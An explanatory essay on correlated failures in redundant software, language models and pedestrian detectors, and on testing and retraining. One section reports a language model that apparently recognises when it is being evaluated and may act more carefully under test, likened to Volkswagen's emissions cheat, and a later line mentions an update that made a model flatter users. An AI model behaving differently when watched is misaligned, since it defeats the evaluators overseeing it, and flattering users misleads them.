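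Safety engineers learned about shared mistakes from conventional software. The student program with the wrong index comes from Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same missile-defence program without talking to each other, then ran a million tests on each version. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of these. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures to expect if the programs had failed independently.

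About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, more than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They measured the angle at one of the points, which must be 0 or 180 degrees, but forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry for this fault and did not think the specification was unclear.

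In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language did not remove these shared failures. Many programs calculated the circle through three points, but the task required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller.

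Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and took the majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs: the worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

Language models make some of the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The mistakes of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and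 Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because it included weaker models. But a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time and erred independently would have been right on 99.6%.

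These figures don't apply directly to a car. Language models learn from much the same texts, whereas a radar's readings don't depend on whether a coat is grey. Two networks that use the same camera are closer to the language models, because both have to detect the grey coat from the same grey pixels.

The system's response when its components disagree also matters. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An emergency brake has no equally safe response, because braking whenever one detector reports a person could cause a collision with the lorry behind.

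Engineers can more easily test whether failures are independent in trained detectors than in highly reliable programs, because the detectors fail more often. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test this for highly reliable programs. If two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and the team would wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, a test with 30,000 pedestrians would show about nine joint misses, while independent detectors would probably show none.

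### When the test differs from the road

These counts assume that a component behaves in use as it did in the test, which is no longer safe to assume for some language models. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model acts more carefully whenever it recognises a test, running more similar tests will make the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

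Conventional software has also behaved differently in tests than in normal use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars switched on their full emissions controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

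People wrote the rule that Volkswagen's software used to recognise the test, so an investigator with the code could find it. A language model can learn to recognise a test during training without anyone intending it, and no line of code contains that ability. The remedy in both cases is to make the test indistinguishable from normal use or to measure normal use itself, as researchers did when they drove Volkswagen's cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board.

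A pedestrian detector's test result can overstate its accuracy even without any attempt to deceive the tester. Werling and colleagues warn about over-fitting, in which a model fits the details of its data too closely. Developers can cause a similar problem by using one test set too often. Suppose they train 20 models that all have a true miss rate of 2% and test each on 10,000 pedestrians. If the models' errors are independent, the best result will be about 1.7% by luck alone. The team would install that model expecting a miss rate of 1.7%, when its true rate is still 2%. Programmers who keep changing a program until it passes a fixed set of tests run the same risk, so here machine learning differs from conventional software only in degree.

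### Patching a program and retraining a model

Butler and Finelli reprint measurements from an older experiment in which researchers repaired a program one bug at a time and measured how often it failed after each repair:

| Bugs removed | Inputs on which the program failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.08% |

Every repair after the first lowered the failure rate, though by very different amounts. The developers did not have to worry that removing one bug would bring back an earlier one. But repair alone cannot make a program reliable enough for a flight control system, because the remaining bugs become so rare that nobody finds them. If the trend in the table continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing.

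Retraining offers no such assurance. Suppose the detector misses 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians, and after retraining with more pictures of grey coats it misses 150. The team may have repaired 50 misses and created none, or it may have repaired 110 and created 60 among the people whom the old model detected. The overall miss rate is the same in both cases. Researchers call these new mistakes negative flips. Carmakers do not seem to publish how many their updates cause, so a team has to measure the rate of negative flips for its own detector.

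The difference arises because retraining usually affects more of a system's behavior than a code fix does. If a programmer adds the missing multiplication to the branch for sensor restarts, the program does what it did before on every other input. Retraining changes millions of weights, and the network uses nearly all of them for every picture, so correcting one error can change the output for other pictures. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o had a similar unintended effect when it made the model flatter users.

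A patch to conventional software can also cause problems elsewhere, because many parts of a large program may depend on the changed line. Anthropic's engineers, for example, exposed a worse bug when they removed an old workaround. Programmers therefore rerun their old tests after each change (regression testing), and developers of models can do the same.

The rule of 3/p gives the size of such a test. To show with 95% confidence that the new detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the old one detected, the team needs to test it on 3,000 of those pedestrians, chosen at random, and find no new misses. The team can use recordings, as long as neither model trained on them. If there are new misses, the team can look at which pedestrians were missed, since missing six people on a crossing is more worrying than missing 60 far from the road.

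Sometimes the team can avoid retraining by changing another part of the system, as Uber did when it repaired the code that used the labels. For the pedestrian in a grey coat at dusk, adding a radar may be the better remedy, because the team can test it separately and it doesn't endanger pedestrians the camera already detects.

A model that keeps learning on the road makes all of this harder. Hunter noted that such a system, unlike a locked one, can acquire further systematic faults after its developers have validated it. Every update could create new misses, and strictly speaking, the 30,000 encounters used as evidence for the old model are not evidence for the updated one. The detector in the emergency brake has frozen weights, so its developers can at least decide when to change the model and restart the count.
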